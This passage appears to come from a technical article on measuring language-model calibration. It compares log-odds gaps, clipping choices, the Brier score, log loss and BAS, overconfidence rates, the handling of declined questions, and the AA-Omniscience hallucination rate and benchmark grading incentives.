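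If the buyer instead stakes enough to win $1 on every answer, each 60% answer needs a stake of $1.50 and each 99% answer a stake of $99. The buyer gains an average of $0.25 per answer in the first group and loses an average of $4 per answer in the second, for a total loss of $1,875. The system's confidence is therefore far too high for this way of betting, although it was too low for the previous one. The average gap in log-odds correctly shows overconfidence here, though it doesn't measure the loss in dollars.

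Log-odds also give a better idea of the risk when a single failure ruins a long task. If an AI agent has to complete 50 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of success, it finishes the task 61% of the time. With a 95% chance per step, it finishes only 8% of the time. Someone who assumed 99% when the true figure was 95% would be off by only 4 points on each step but by 53 points on the whole task.

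### Confidences of 0% and 100%

The log-odds of 100% are infinite, and those of 0% are negative infinity, so neither can go into the formula. Researchers usually *clip* these probabilities, replacing them with an arbitrary value just inside the limit. Igoe and colleagues clip at 0.1% and 99.9% when they measure changes in log-odds, while *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), a paper on forecasting, clips at 0.0001% and 99.9999%.

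The choice matters because language models often report complete certainty. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. When Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100% in Dai and Wang's test, it was right 79% of the time. The size of that error depends on the clipping:

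| Value used for 100% | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | 3.3 |
| 99.9% | 21 | 5.6 |
| 99.9999% | 21 | 12.5 |

Clipping also changes the slope. If the system in the two-group example reported 100% wherever it now reports 99%, its slope would be 0.32 with clipping at 99.9% and 0.16 with clipping at 99.9999%. The system would look overconfident either way, but much more so with the second limit. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* records how many predictions lie at the limits, which helps readers judge how much the clipping matters.

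Leaving out extreme values can also bias the result. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted slopes to prediction-market prices and excluded those below 5 cents or above 95 cents. Prices move in one-cent steps, and a step from 98 to 99 cents changes the log-odds by 0.70, compared with 0.04 for a step from 50 to 51. This is a sensible reason to exclude extreme prices, but the same rule would remove every 99% answer from the two-group example and leave only the underconfident half.

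### Few errors at high confidence

At high confidence, the gap in log-odds depends on a few errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 answers at 99% confidence. It has a 37% chance of making no errors, in which case the log-odds of its accuracy are infinite. It has an 18% chance of making two, which would make it look overconfident by 0.70 in log-odds. The same two results would give gaps of only −1 and +1 percentage points in probability.

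Logistic regression doesn't need an accuracy for each group, so it can handle a group with no errors, but a few high-confidence answers can still change the slope a lot. If the answer key in the two-group example had wrongly marked 10 answers given at 99% confidence as incorrect, correcting it would raise the slope from 0.50 to 0.63. Correcting 10 such answers at 60% would lower the slope only to 0.48. Either correction would change the signed gap by 1 point.

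### Curves that a line can't fit

A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 don't prove that a system is calibrated, and *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) notes that researchers call this result only "weak calibration". Suppose a system gives equal numbers of answers at 50%, 75% and 90% confidence, and is right 55%, 65% and 95% of the time. The fitted slope is exactly 1, and the intercept and signed gap are both 0. But the system is overconfident by 10 percentage points at 75% confidence and underconfident by 5 points at both 50% and 90%.

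A line no longer fits the two-group example once its answers become event probabilities. In this yes-or-no version, the forecasts are 1%, 40%, 60% and 99%, and the events happen 5%, 30%, 70% and 95% of the time. The fitted line has a slope of about 0.7 and an intercept of about −0.08, which indicates overconfidence across the scale. It would change the log-odds of a 60% forecast from 0.405 to 0.7 × 0.405 − 0.08 = 0.20, lowering the forecast to 55% even though those events happen 70% of the time. This correction improves the log loss but worsens the Brier score from 0.135 to 0.137. The slope for the same system's answer confidence was 0.50, so a slope is hard to interpret unless the researcher says whether it describes answer confidence or event probabilities.

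*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that its language-model forecasters were overconfident about "yes" on questions that mostly resolved "no", but close to calibrated elsewhere. The researchers therefore moved forecasts above 30% halfway towards 30%, and lower ones a fifth of the way, so 80% became 55% and 10% became 14%. They chose these settings on one set of questions and used them unchanged on another, where their whole system, including this correction, beat the best alternative by 18% on the Brier score.

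*Beta calibration* uses separate slopes for $\ln p$ and $\ln(1-p)$, which lets the line bend. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes the ordinary line as the special case with equal slopes. But the bend is always near 50%, and *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) gives an example in which beta calibration fails because the real curve bends elsewhere. Beta calibration would also do little for the yes-or-no version of the two-group example, because the errors there are the same on both sides of 50%.

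Le checked for such problems by comparing the line with a more flexible curve, fitted by isotonic regression. At a price of 75 cents, the curve gave an 89% chance for political events and 69% for weather events. This agreed with the slopes, which were mostly above 1 for politics and below 1 for weather in the last two days before an event. The verdicts therefore didn't depend on assuming a straight line.

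## How heavily confidently wrong answers count

Scoring rules differ most in how they treat wrong answers given with near certainty. The next table compares the Brier score and log loss with the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues designed BAS for language models whose users can ignore an answer they don't trust (*BAS*, 2026). Higher BAS values are better, so negative values are penalties.

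| Confidence in the wrong answer | Brier penalty | Log loss | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 | −0.32 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | −3.62 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 6.91 | −5.91 |

The penalty for a wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence is 2.8 times the penalty at 60% under the Brier score, 7.5 times under log loss and 19 times under BAS. At 99% confidence, the Brier penalty is already close to its maximum of 1, while the other two still grow by about 2.3 each time the distance from 100% shrinks to a tenth, such as from 99% to 99.9%.

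### The excess loss of each group

To isolate the cost of miscalibration, a researcher can subtract the score that the system would have had if it had stated its actual accuracy. For answers with confidence $p$ that are right with frequency $q$, the excess is

$$\text{Brier: } (p-q)^2 \qquad \text{log loss: } q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

In the two-group example, the two scores disagree about which fault is worse:

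| Group | Brier excess per answer | Log loss excess per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% confidence, 70% right | 0.0100 | 0.022 |
| 99% confidence, 95% right | 0.0016 | 0.041 |

Both groups have 500 answers, so the underconfident group accounts for 86% of the Brier excess but only 34% of the log loss excess. This is why extremizing improved the example's Brier score but worsened its log loss.

### The rule behind BAS

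Wu and colleagues start from a user who can accept an answer or ignore it. Ignoring it is worth 0, and accepting a right answer is worth 1. Accepting a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the user's situation. At $t$ = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1, and at $t$ = 0.9 it costs 9. If the answer is right with probability $q$, accepting it is worth on average

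$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

so the user should accept when $q$ is at least $t$. The user doesn't know $q$ and goes by the stated confidence $p$ instead, accepting when $p \ge t$. BAS is the average result over users with every value of $t$ from 0 to 1, in equal numbers. Only users with $t$ up to $p$ accept, so a right answer scores $p$, and a wrong one scores

$$-\int_0^p \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = p + \ln(1-p)$$

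In the two-group example, underconfidence harms only users whose threshold $t$ is between 0.6 and 0.7, and overconfidence harms only those whose threshold is between 0.95 and 0.99. A user with $t$ = 0.65 ignores the answers given with 60% confidence and misses a gain of 350 − 150 × 1.86 = 71. A user with $t$ = 0.97 accepts the answers given with 99% confidence and ends up with 475 − 25 × 32.3, a loss of about 333. A user with $t$ = 0.9 accepts the 99% answers and ignores the 60% ones, which is the right choice given the answers' actual accuracy.

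The same idea describes the other two scores. For each of them, the excess loss is

$$\int_q^p (t-q)\,w(t)\,dt$$

with a different weight $w(t)$ on the thresholds:

| Score | Weight | At 1% | At 60% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log loss | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 101 | 4.2 | 101 |
| BAS | 1/(1 − t) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 100 |

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that log loss suits someone who wants high precision near 0% and 100%, while the Brier score suits someone who wants precision more evenly across the scale. BAS suits someone who wants it only near 100%. In the two-group example, underconfidence lowers BAS by 0.014 per answer and overconfidence lowers it by 0.040.

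The Brier score can also be derived from users' decisions, though Wu and colleagues list such a derivation as something BAS has and the Brier score lacks. If the same users instead gain $1-t$ from a right answer and lose $t$ from a wrong one, each user's threshold stays the same, and the average result is half the accuracy minus half the Brier score. BAS therefore penalizes confident errors harshly because of one assumption, that a right answer is worth the same to every user, however much that user would lose from a wrong one.

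### Twelve models on three tests

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, to answer short factual questions (SimpleQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition mathematics problems (AIME), and to give a confidence for each answer.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 9% to 33% | 49 to 84 points | −3.86 to −0.48 |
| MedQA | 75% to 92% | 3 to 14 points | 0.39 to 0.76 |
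| AIME | 5% to 85% | 6 to 85 points | −6.52 to 0.57 |

A calibrated or underconfident system has an expected BAS of at least zero, because its users accept only answers that are worth accepting. All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so they were overconfident on at least some of those questions. Because they got so few answers right, most of their calibration error must also be overconfidence.

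A positive BAS is harder to interpret because it rises with accuracy as well as calibration. The two-group example scores 0.54 and would score 0.57 if it were perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't tell from either score whether the system has a fault or what the fault is.

GPT-4o solved 11.7% of the AIME problems and scored −5.06. Mistral Small solved only 5% but scored higher, at −1.68. A model with the same confidence on every problem would have to be wrong every time at 99.8% confidence to score −5.06. GPT-4o's ECE of 74 points means its average confidence was at most about 85%, so it must have given many of its wrong answers with confidence at or very near 100%.

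Changing the prompt and correcting the confidences afterwards both had a large effect on the score. Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25. Correcting the confidences with isotonic regression instead raised it to 0.02. A model with Llama's accuracy of 19% would score about the same by reporting 19% every time, so the correction removed the overconfidence without making the confidences much more informative.

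### Equal calibration error, unequal BAS

An appendix to the same paper compares two invented models on four questions. Both answer the first two correctly and the last two incorrectly.

| | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0.32 |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 99% | 1% | −0.45 |

Wu and colleagues give both models an ECE of 30 points, and a single error at 99% confidence accounts for the difference in BAS. But they calculate this "ECE" without bins, as the average distance between each answer's confidence and its mark, which is the formula that rewards claims of certainty. With ten ordinary bins, Model A's ECE is still 30 points, but Model B's is 30 or 20, depending on whether the 90% answers share a bin with the 99% answer.

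This also holds for real models. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy (19% and 20%) and ECE (68 and 69 points), but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers at nearly 100% confidence. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 95% to 100% lowers its BAS by 6.2, with confidence capped at 99.99% as in the paper. Such an increase on 28% of the questions would be enough to explain the whole difference in BAS, but would add only 1.4 points to Llama's ECE.

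*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* has a more extreme case, in which a language model judged whether AI agents had completed office tasks. One method asked the judge for a percentage, and another took the share of ten true-or-false verdicts that came out "true". The two methods had similar ECEs (49 and 45 points) and Brier scores (0.47 and 0.45), but their BAS values were −0.57 and −13.72. The second method easily produces 100% confidence, because ten matching verdicts are enough. The size of the BAS difference means little, however, because no single answer can score below −8.21 with the confidence cap the paper describes. The average of −13.72 must have been calculated with a cap much closer to 100%.

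### Whether log loss treats both errors alike

Wu and colleagues say that log loss penalizes underconfidence and overconfidence "symmetrically", whereas BAS is harsher on overconfidence. This is correct in the sense that a right answer at 1% confidence has the same log loss as a wrong answer at 99%, while BAS scores them 0.01 and −3.62. But models rarely give an answer with only 1% confidence.

Underconfidence usually means stating 80% for answers that are right 90% of the time. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compared errors of this kind. He proved that when an outcome is more likely than not, log loss penalizes overstating its probability more than understating it by the same amount. The Brier score penalizes both equally. Here is the excess loss for errors of 9 points in either direction:

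| Actual accuracy | Stated confidence | Brier | Log loss | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.008 | 0.144 | 0.140 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.008 | 0.144 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.005 |

For answers that are usually right, log loss is nearly as lopsided as BAS. The two differ for answers that are usually wrong, where log loss heavily penalizes a confidence of 1% and BAS barely does. Wu and colleagues found that BAS and log loss were highly correlated across their models and tests and attribute this to the models' overconfidence. The two metrics' similar weights near 100% would also produce this correlation.

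Some proper scores instead penalize underconfidence more than overconfidence. Machete proved this for the *spherical score*, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. With an actual accuracy of 90%, its excess is 0.0065 for a report of 81% and 0.0046 for a report of 99%. Knowing that a score is proper is therefore not enough to determine which error it penalizes more.

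### Overconfidence rates

Many studies skip scoring rules and count wrong answers above a confidence threshold. They call the result an overconfidence rate or a high-confidence error rate, but they divide by different totals. With a threshold of 90%, the two-group example has 25 such errors, which gives three different rates:

| What the rate measures | Two-group example |
|---|---|
| Share of confident answers that are wrong | 25 of 500, or 5% |
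| Share of wrong answers that are confident | 25 of 175, or 14% |
| Share of all answers that are both | 25 of 1,000, or 2.5% |

Nel uses the first definition for KalshiBench, and Rathi and colleagues apply it to strongly worded answers. A rate above the limit that calibration allows indicates overconfidence, and all five models Nel tested exceeded that limit above 90% confidence. But the conclusion can depend on the threshold. Above 70% confidence, the rates for Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 were 25% to 27%, within the limit of 30%. Qwen3's rate was about 32% at both thresholds, so its answers were no more reliable above 90% confidence than above 70%.

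*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six companies, uses the second definition. The models gave 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) with at least 80% confidence. A high rate doesn't by itself show overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated model that reported 95% confidence on every question would have a rate of 100%. The rate also depended on the marking, and fell to about 50% after the researchers provisionally reviewed which answers were really wrong.

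*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) uses the third definition, counting wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 as a share of all cases. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 31.7% for Meta AI. The paper describes the rate as a measure of risk, not calibration. This is right because the rate also rises when a model is less accurate.

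None of these rates can show that a system is underconfident overall. Only wrong answers add to the count, and each counts as overconfidence, even when a calibrated system would have made just as many errors. A low rate among confident answers could reveal underconfidence above the threshold if the researcher compared it with the average confidence there, but answers below the threshold don't affect it. If the system in the two-group example stated 10% confidence instead of 60%, it would be underconfident by 60 points on half of its answers, and its rate among confident answers would still be 5%.

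On the easiest version of the lifespan task, the models that Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident, but the 8% of answers they got wrong would still raise an overconfidence rate wherever the stated confidence was above the threshold. In a much smaller experiment, Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages and genders. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, so it was underconfident by 27 points, which a count of confident mistakes would miss. Three texts are too few to conclude much about the model in general.

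A low error rate among high-probability answers can also hide poor confidence numbers overall. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports error rates among answers with a probability of at least 90%. Kev 4B was wrong on 6 of 199 such answers (3.0%), and Solar Decide on 110 of 1,017 (10.8%). Yet Kev had the worst Brier score of the six models compared, 0.173, while Solar's was 0.134. Only 16% of Kev's answers had a probability that high, so the error rate leaves out the other 84%.

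### Training on different scoring rules

A developer can also use a scoring rule as a training reward, and the weight it gives to confident errors might then change how the model forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested this with the open model GPT-OSS-120B in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026). They trained five copies on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, changing only the scoring rule between copies. Each copy made eight forecasts per question, and the training reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight.

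The researchers used five strictly proper scoring rules: log loss, the Brier score, the spherical score and two rules from the *beta family*, whose weights are proportional to $t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}$. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities. Beta(8,8) puts most weight around 50%, so a small error near 10% counts less than a thousandth as much as one near 50%. The test used 965 other questions, with five forecasts for each.

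| Training rule | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 11.0 points |
| Log loss | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 4.3 points |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 5.7 points |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 5.4 points |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 4.5 points |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 9.5 points |

Training on any of the rules improved all three measures, mostly by much more than the rules differed from each other. The exception is Beta(8,8), which left ECE almost as high as before training. That fits its weights, which give almost no reward for precision at low probabilities. Many good forecasts should be low here because only 28.5% of the questions resolved "yes".

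In this first comparison, the models trained on log loss and on the Brier score each did best on the measure they were trained on. But when Turtel and colleagues trained both versions three times with different random seeds, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and a lower average ECE (4.3 against 6.6 points). The other three rules had only one training run each, so small differences between them could be chance.

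A statistical model of the errors showed a more stable difference. Over the three runs, the log-trained forecasts had less systematic bias and less random variation, while the Brier-trained forecasts made more use of relevant information. Random variation pushes forecasts towards overconfidence, so a heavy penalty for extreme misses may help to prevent it. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the ECE has no sign and the paper doesn't report whether any version was overconfident or underconfident. The researchers also limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% during training, which kept the log penalty below 7.

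### Whether a few extreme errors should decide

One argument for letting confidently wrong answers decide the result is that they are strong evidence against a system. An answer given with 99.99% confidence should be wrong only once in 10,000 times, so log loss penalizes that error heavily. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, recommends log loss when the ranking of forecasters matters. Bickel also points out that it is the only rule consistent with using Bayes factors, which compare how probable each forecaster made the actual results.

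In the two-group example, the 500 answers given at 99% have a total excess log loss of 20.6. The observed results are therefore $e^{20.6}$, or about 900 million, times as probable if the true accuracy is 95% as if it is the stated 99%. For the 60% answers, the factor is about 49,000. Both faults are beyond reasonable doubt, but the evidence for overconfidence is stronger, even though its gap in percentage points is smaller.

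McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* builds on another property of log loss: it is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. This separates log loss from the Brier score only for questions with three or more possible outcomes. When an answer is either right or wrong, the probability of one outcome fixes the other, so the Brier score has the same property.

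The other argument is about harm. In medicine, a confident mistake can lead someone to act without checking, while an underconfident right answer usually leads only to a second look. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) therefore reserves the term "dangerous overconfidence" for answers that are wrong, clinically risky and highly confident. But this is a reason to weight answers by the harm they could do, which confidence alone doesn't measure. Log loss penalizes a wrong film release date as much as a wrong drug dose given with the same confidence.

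The first problem with letting a few errors decide the result is luck. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 answers at 99.9% confidence, it has about a 10% chance of making at least one error, and a single error raises its average log loss to about nine times the expected value. Rounding makes this worse. A model that can report only whole percentages should round 99.6% confidence to 100%, and the penalty for being wrong then depends on the cap the researcher chose.

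Marking mistakes are probably the more serious problem, because a confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks the same as a confident error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic marker that rejected "Hazell" because the answer key said "James Hazell", and a key that gave the wrong number of Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors. Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by 4 points for a DeepSeek model and 3 for Claude Sonnet, and made both look substantially better calibrated.

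Far fewer corrections could change the verdict in the two-group example. If 10 of the 25 errors at 99% confidence turned out to be mistakes in the answer key, that group's accuracy would rise from 95% to 97%, and its log loss excess would fall from 0.041 to 0.013 per answer. Underconfidence, at 0.022, would then be the worse fault under log loss as well as under the Brier score. Ten wrong marks in 1,000 is a low error rate for a benchmark, so a verdict that rests on confident errors depends on those few answers being marked correctly. A researcher would have to recheck just 25 answers here.

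## What is done with questions the system declines

A system can avoid confident mistakes by declining questions or replying "I don't know". A declined question has no answer to mark and usually no confidence number, so researchers have to decide how to count it. Their decision can make the same system look overconfident or underconfident, because a system that declines sensibly skips the questions it is least confident about.

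Suppose the system in the two-group example declines every question on which its confidence is below 80%. It now gives only the 500 answers at 99%, of which 475 are right, so it looks overconfident by 4 points. When it answered every question, it was underconfident by 3. Its knowledge and confidence have not changed, but the answers on which it was too cautious are no longer counted.

### Ways to count a declined question

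Researchers can drop declined questions, count them as wrong, count them as answers with low confidence, or score them separately. The first three treatments give very different results for the same system:

| Treatment of the 500 declined questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers them after all | 79.5% | 82.5% | −3 points |
| Dropped | 99% | 95% | +4 points |
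| Counted as wrong, at the original 60% confidence | 79.5% | 47.5% | +32 points |
| Counted as wrong, at 0% confidence | 49.5% | 47.5% | +2 points |
| Withheld answers marked, at an assumed 25% confidence | 62% | 82.5% | −20.5 points |

Dropping declined questions gives the right figure for someone who acts only on the answers the system provides. It is a poor way to compare two systems that decline different questions, because each is then scored on a different set.

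Counting a declined question as wrong makes sense in a measure of usefulness, because the user got no answer. In a measure of calibration, it treats "I don't know" as a false claim made with 60% confidence. Setting the confidence to 0% avoids this, but then every declined question counts as perfectly calibrated, and a system could bring its calibration gap close to zero by declining nearly everything.

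Assuming a low confidence creates a different problem, because almost all of the 20.5 points of underconfidence in the last row come from the researcher's choice of 25%. If the researcher can get the system to give its withheld answers and its real confidence in them, the gap returns to −3 points.

A researcher can account for declined questions separately by reporting coverage next to the gap (here 50% coverage and +4 points) or by giving "I don't know" its own score. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a declined question scores 0, the system earns 475 − 25 = 450 points when it declines half the questions and 825 − 175 = 650 when it answers them all.

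### The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, uses this last scheme. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to make it clear if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A language model then marks each reply as correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$), and the company reports three figures:

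$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the system did not answer correctly. When the system in the two-group example answers everything, all 175 of its failures are wrong answers, so its rate is 100%. When it declines below 80% confidence, it has 25 wrong answers and 500 declined questions, and the rate drops to 25/525, or 4.8%. Users also lose 350 right answers, and the index falls from 65 to 45.

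A system that always answers has a rate of 100% even if it is right 99% of the time. The rate can also rise when a system improves. If the system that declined 500 questions learned the right answers to 400 of them, its rate would rise from 4.8% (25/525) to 20% (25/125) with no additional errors.

### Rates in autumn 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the old ones. These are some of the rates from October and November:

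| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

(The first figure is from the company's November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the next two are from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The last two are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the new version.)

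Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest index, 67. It got about 12% of the questions wrong, which is the difference between the two. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra, although only about 12 in 91 of the answers it gave, or 13%, were wrong.

The models with the lowest hallucination rates answer fewer questions. Apart from Fable 5.2, no model has an index above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, an index of 64 requires an accuracy of about 65%, so Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort can't have answered much more than 65% of the questions correctly. They must have declined, or answered only partially, about a third of the questions or more. Very small models can also have low rates. In September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B with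 the lowest rate, 1%, on the old question set.

The hallucination rate also affects the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% in the index, and the share of failures that are not wrong answers has a weight of 5%. A model can therefore score lower on the index after learning more. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to some of the questions it now declines, amounting to 1% of the test, its accuracy would rise to 80% and its hallucination rate to 12/20, or 60%. It would gain 0.10 points on the index for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination.

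Other organizations use the name "hallucination rate" for different measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on the day of release. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for the same model at maximum effort. The choice of denominator can account for part of such a difference. For example, Fable 5.2's wrong answers are 12% of all questions, 13% of its definite answers and 57% of its failures.

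### What the rate leaves open about calibration

The hallucination rate shows how readily a model guesses. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92% on the old question set, compared with 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose by only 4 points, so most of the change must come from questions that the older model got wrong and the newer one declined. A model with high accuracy may still guess often. The Decoder reported that when GPT-5.5 set the accuracy record at 57%, its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

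Willingness to guess is a matter of where a model draws the line, and the prompt gives no number. One model might answer whenever it has a 20% chance of being right, and another might want to be 90% sure. Both could be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a calibrated system's confidence is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and it answers only above a threshold $t$. Its hallucination rate is then

$$\frac{(1-t)^2}{1+t^2}$$

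| Answers only above | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (answers everything) | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 25% | 47% | 53% | 19 |
| 50% | 38% | 20% | 25 |
| 75% | 22% | 4% | 19 |

Real confidences aren't spread this evenly, but the example shows that a perfectly calibrated system can have any rate. The index is highest at a threshold of 50%, because a wrong answer lowers it by as much as a right answer raises it.

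Jackson and colleagues nevertheless describe low rates as a sign of good calibration. They call Claude 4.5 Haiku more reliable than models of similar accuracy because its rate is only 26%. Their published figures also show how often each model was wrong when it committed to an answer:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
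| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

(The last two columns, and the rate for Claude 4.1 Opus, follow from the other figures. Definite answers exclude partially correct ones.)

Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate and GPT-5 the highest, but Haiku's definite answers were wrong slightly more often than GPT-5's. Both models would have been overconfident by nearly 50 points if they had stated 90% confidence in every definite answer, and underconfident if they had stated 30%. AA-Omniscience doesn't record confidence, so it can't distinguish a model that is highly confident in a wrong answer from one that has little confidence in it.

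### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame guessing on right-or-wrong grading, under which "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. In the two-group example, the system that declines below 80% confidence would score 47.5% under this grading, instead of the 82.5% it would score by answering every question.

Kalai and colleagues examine ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. They conclude that adding hallucination tests won't be enough, because a model that admits uncertainty would do well on those tests but score lower than a bluffing model on nearly all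 the others.

They propose changing the existing benchmarks instead. Each question would include the penalty for a mistake and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident. The points for a confidence target $t$ match those in the derivation of BAS: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. At a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3).

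Some exams already work this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues consider it essential to state the penalty, which most earlier work on hallucination penalties did not do. A single model can adjust its caution to each stated penalty, but if the penalty is hidden, no imperfect model can be the best for every penalty.

Testing a model at several targets would also show whether its confidence matches its accuracy, without asking it for a number. The paper calls this property "behavioral calibration". At a target of 65%, the system in the two-group example would decline the questions on which it is 60% confident. At a target of 50%, it would answer them and get 70% right, which shows that it was too cautious at 65%. At a target of 97%, it would still give the answers on which it is 99% confident, although only 95% of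 them are right, so the test would also show that it is overconfident on those questions.

AA-Omniscience adopts only part of the proposal. Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues as their reason for penalizing wrong answers, but they don't state the penalty in their prompt. They also point out a weakness of this penalty: a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest halving the penalty as a possible remedy, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above one-third instead of one-half.

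The incentive argument is mathematically sound, but the paper includes no experiment in which a model trained under stated penalties hallucinates less. In Turtel and colleagues' forecasting experiment, training on proper scoring rules improved calibration, which gives the argument some indirect support. A stated penalty helps only if the model's confidence is lower on answers that are more likely to be wrong. A model that is 95% confident in right and wrong answers alike will answer every question when the confidence target is 90%.

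The paper also shows that a model that makes few errors isn't necessarily well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues call a base model calibrated if the total probability it assigns to the responses it considers likely matches their share of the training text. They prove that such a model must make errors about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, for example, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A system that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated in this sense. The theorem concerns how well a model imitates text, so it doesn't rule out an assistant that declines such questions and whose stated confidence matches its accuracy.

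### Hedged and unusable answers

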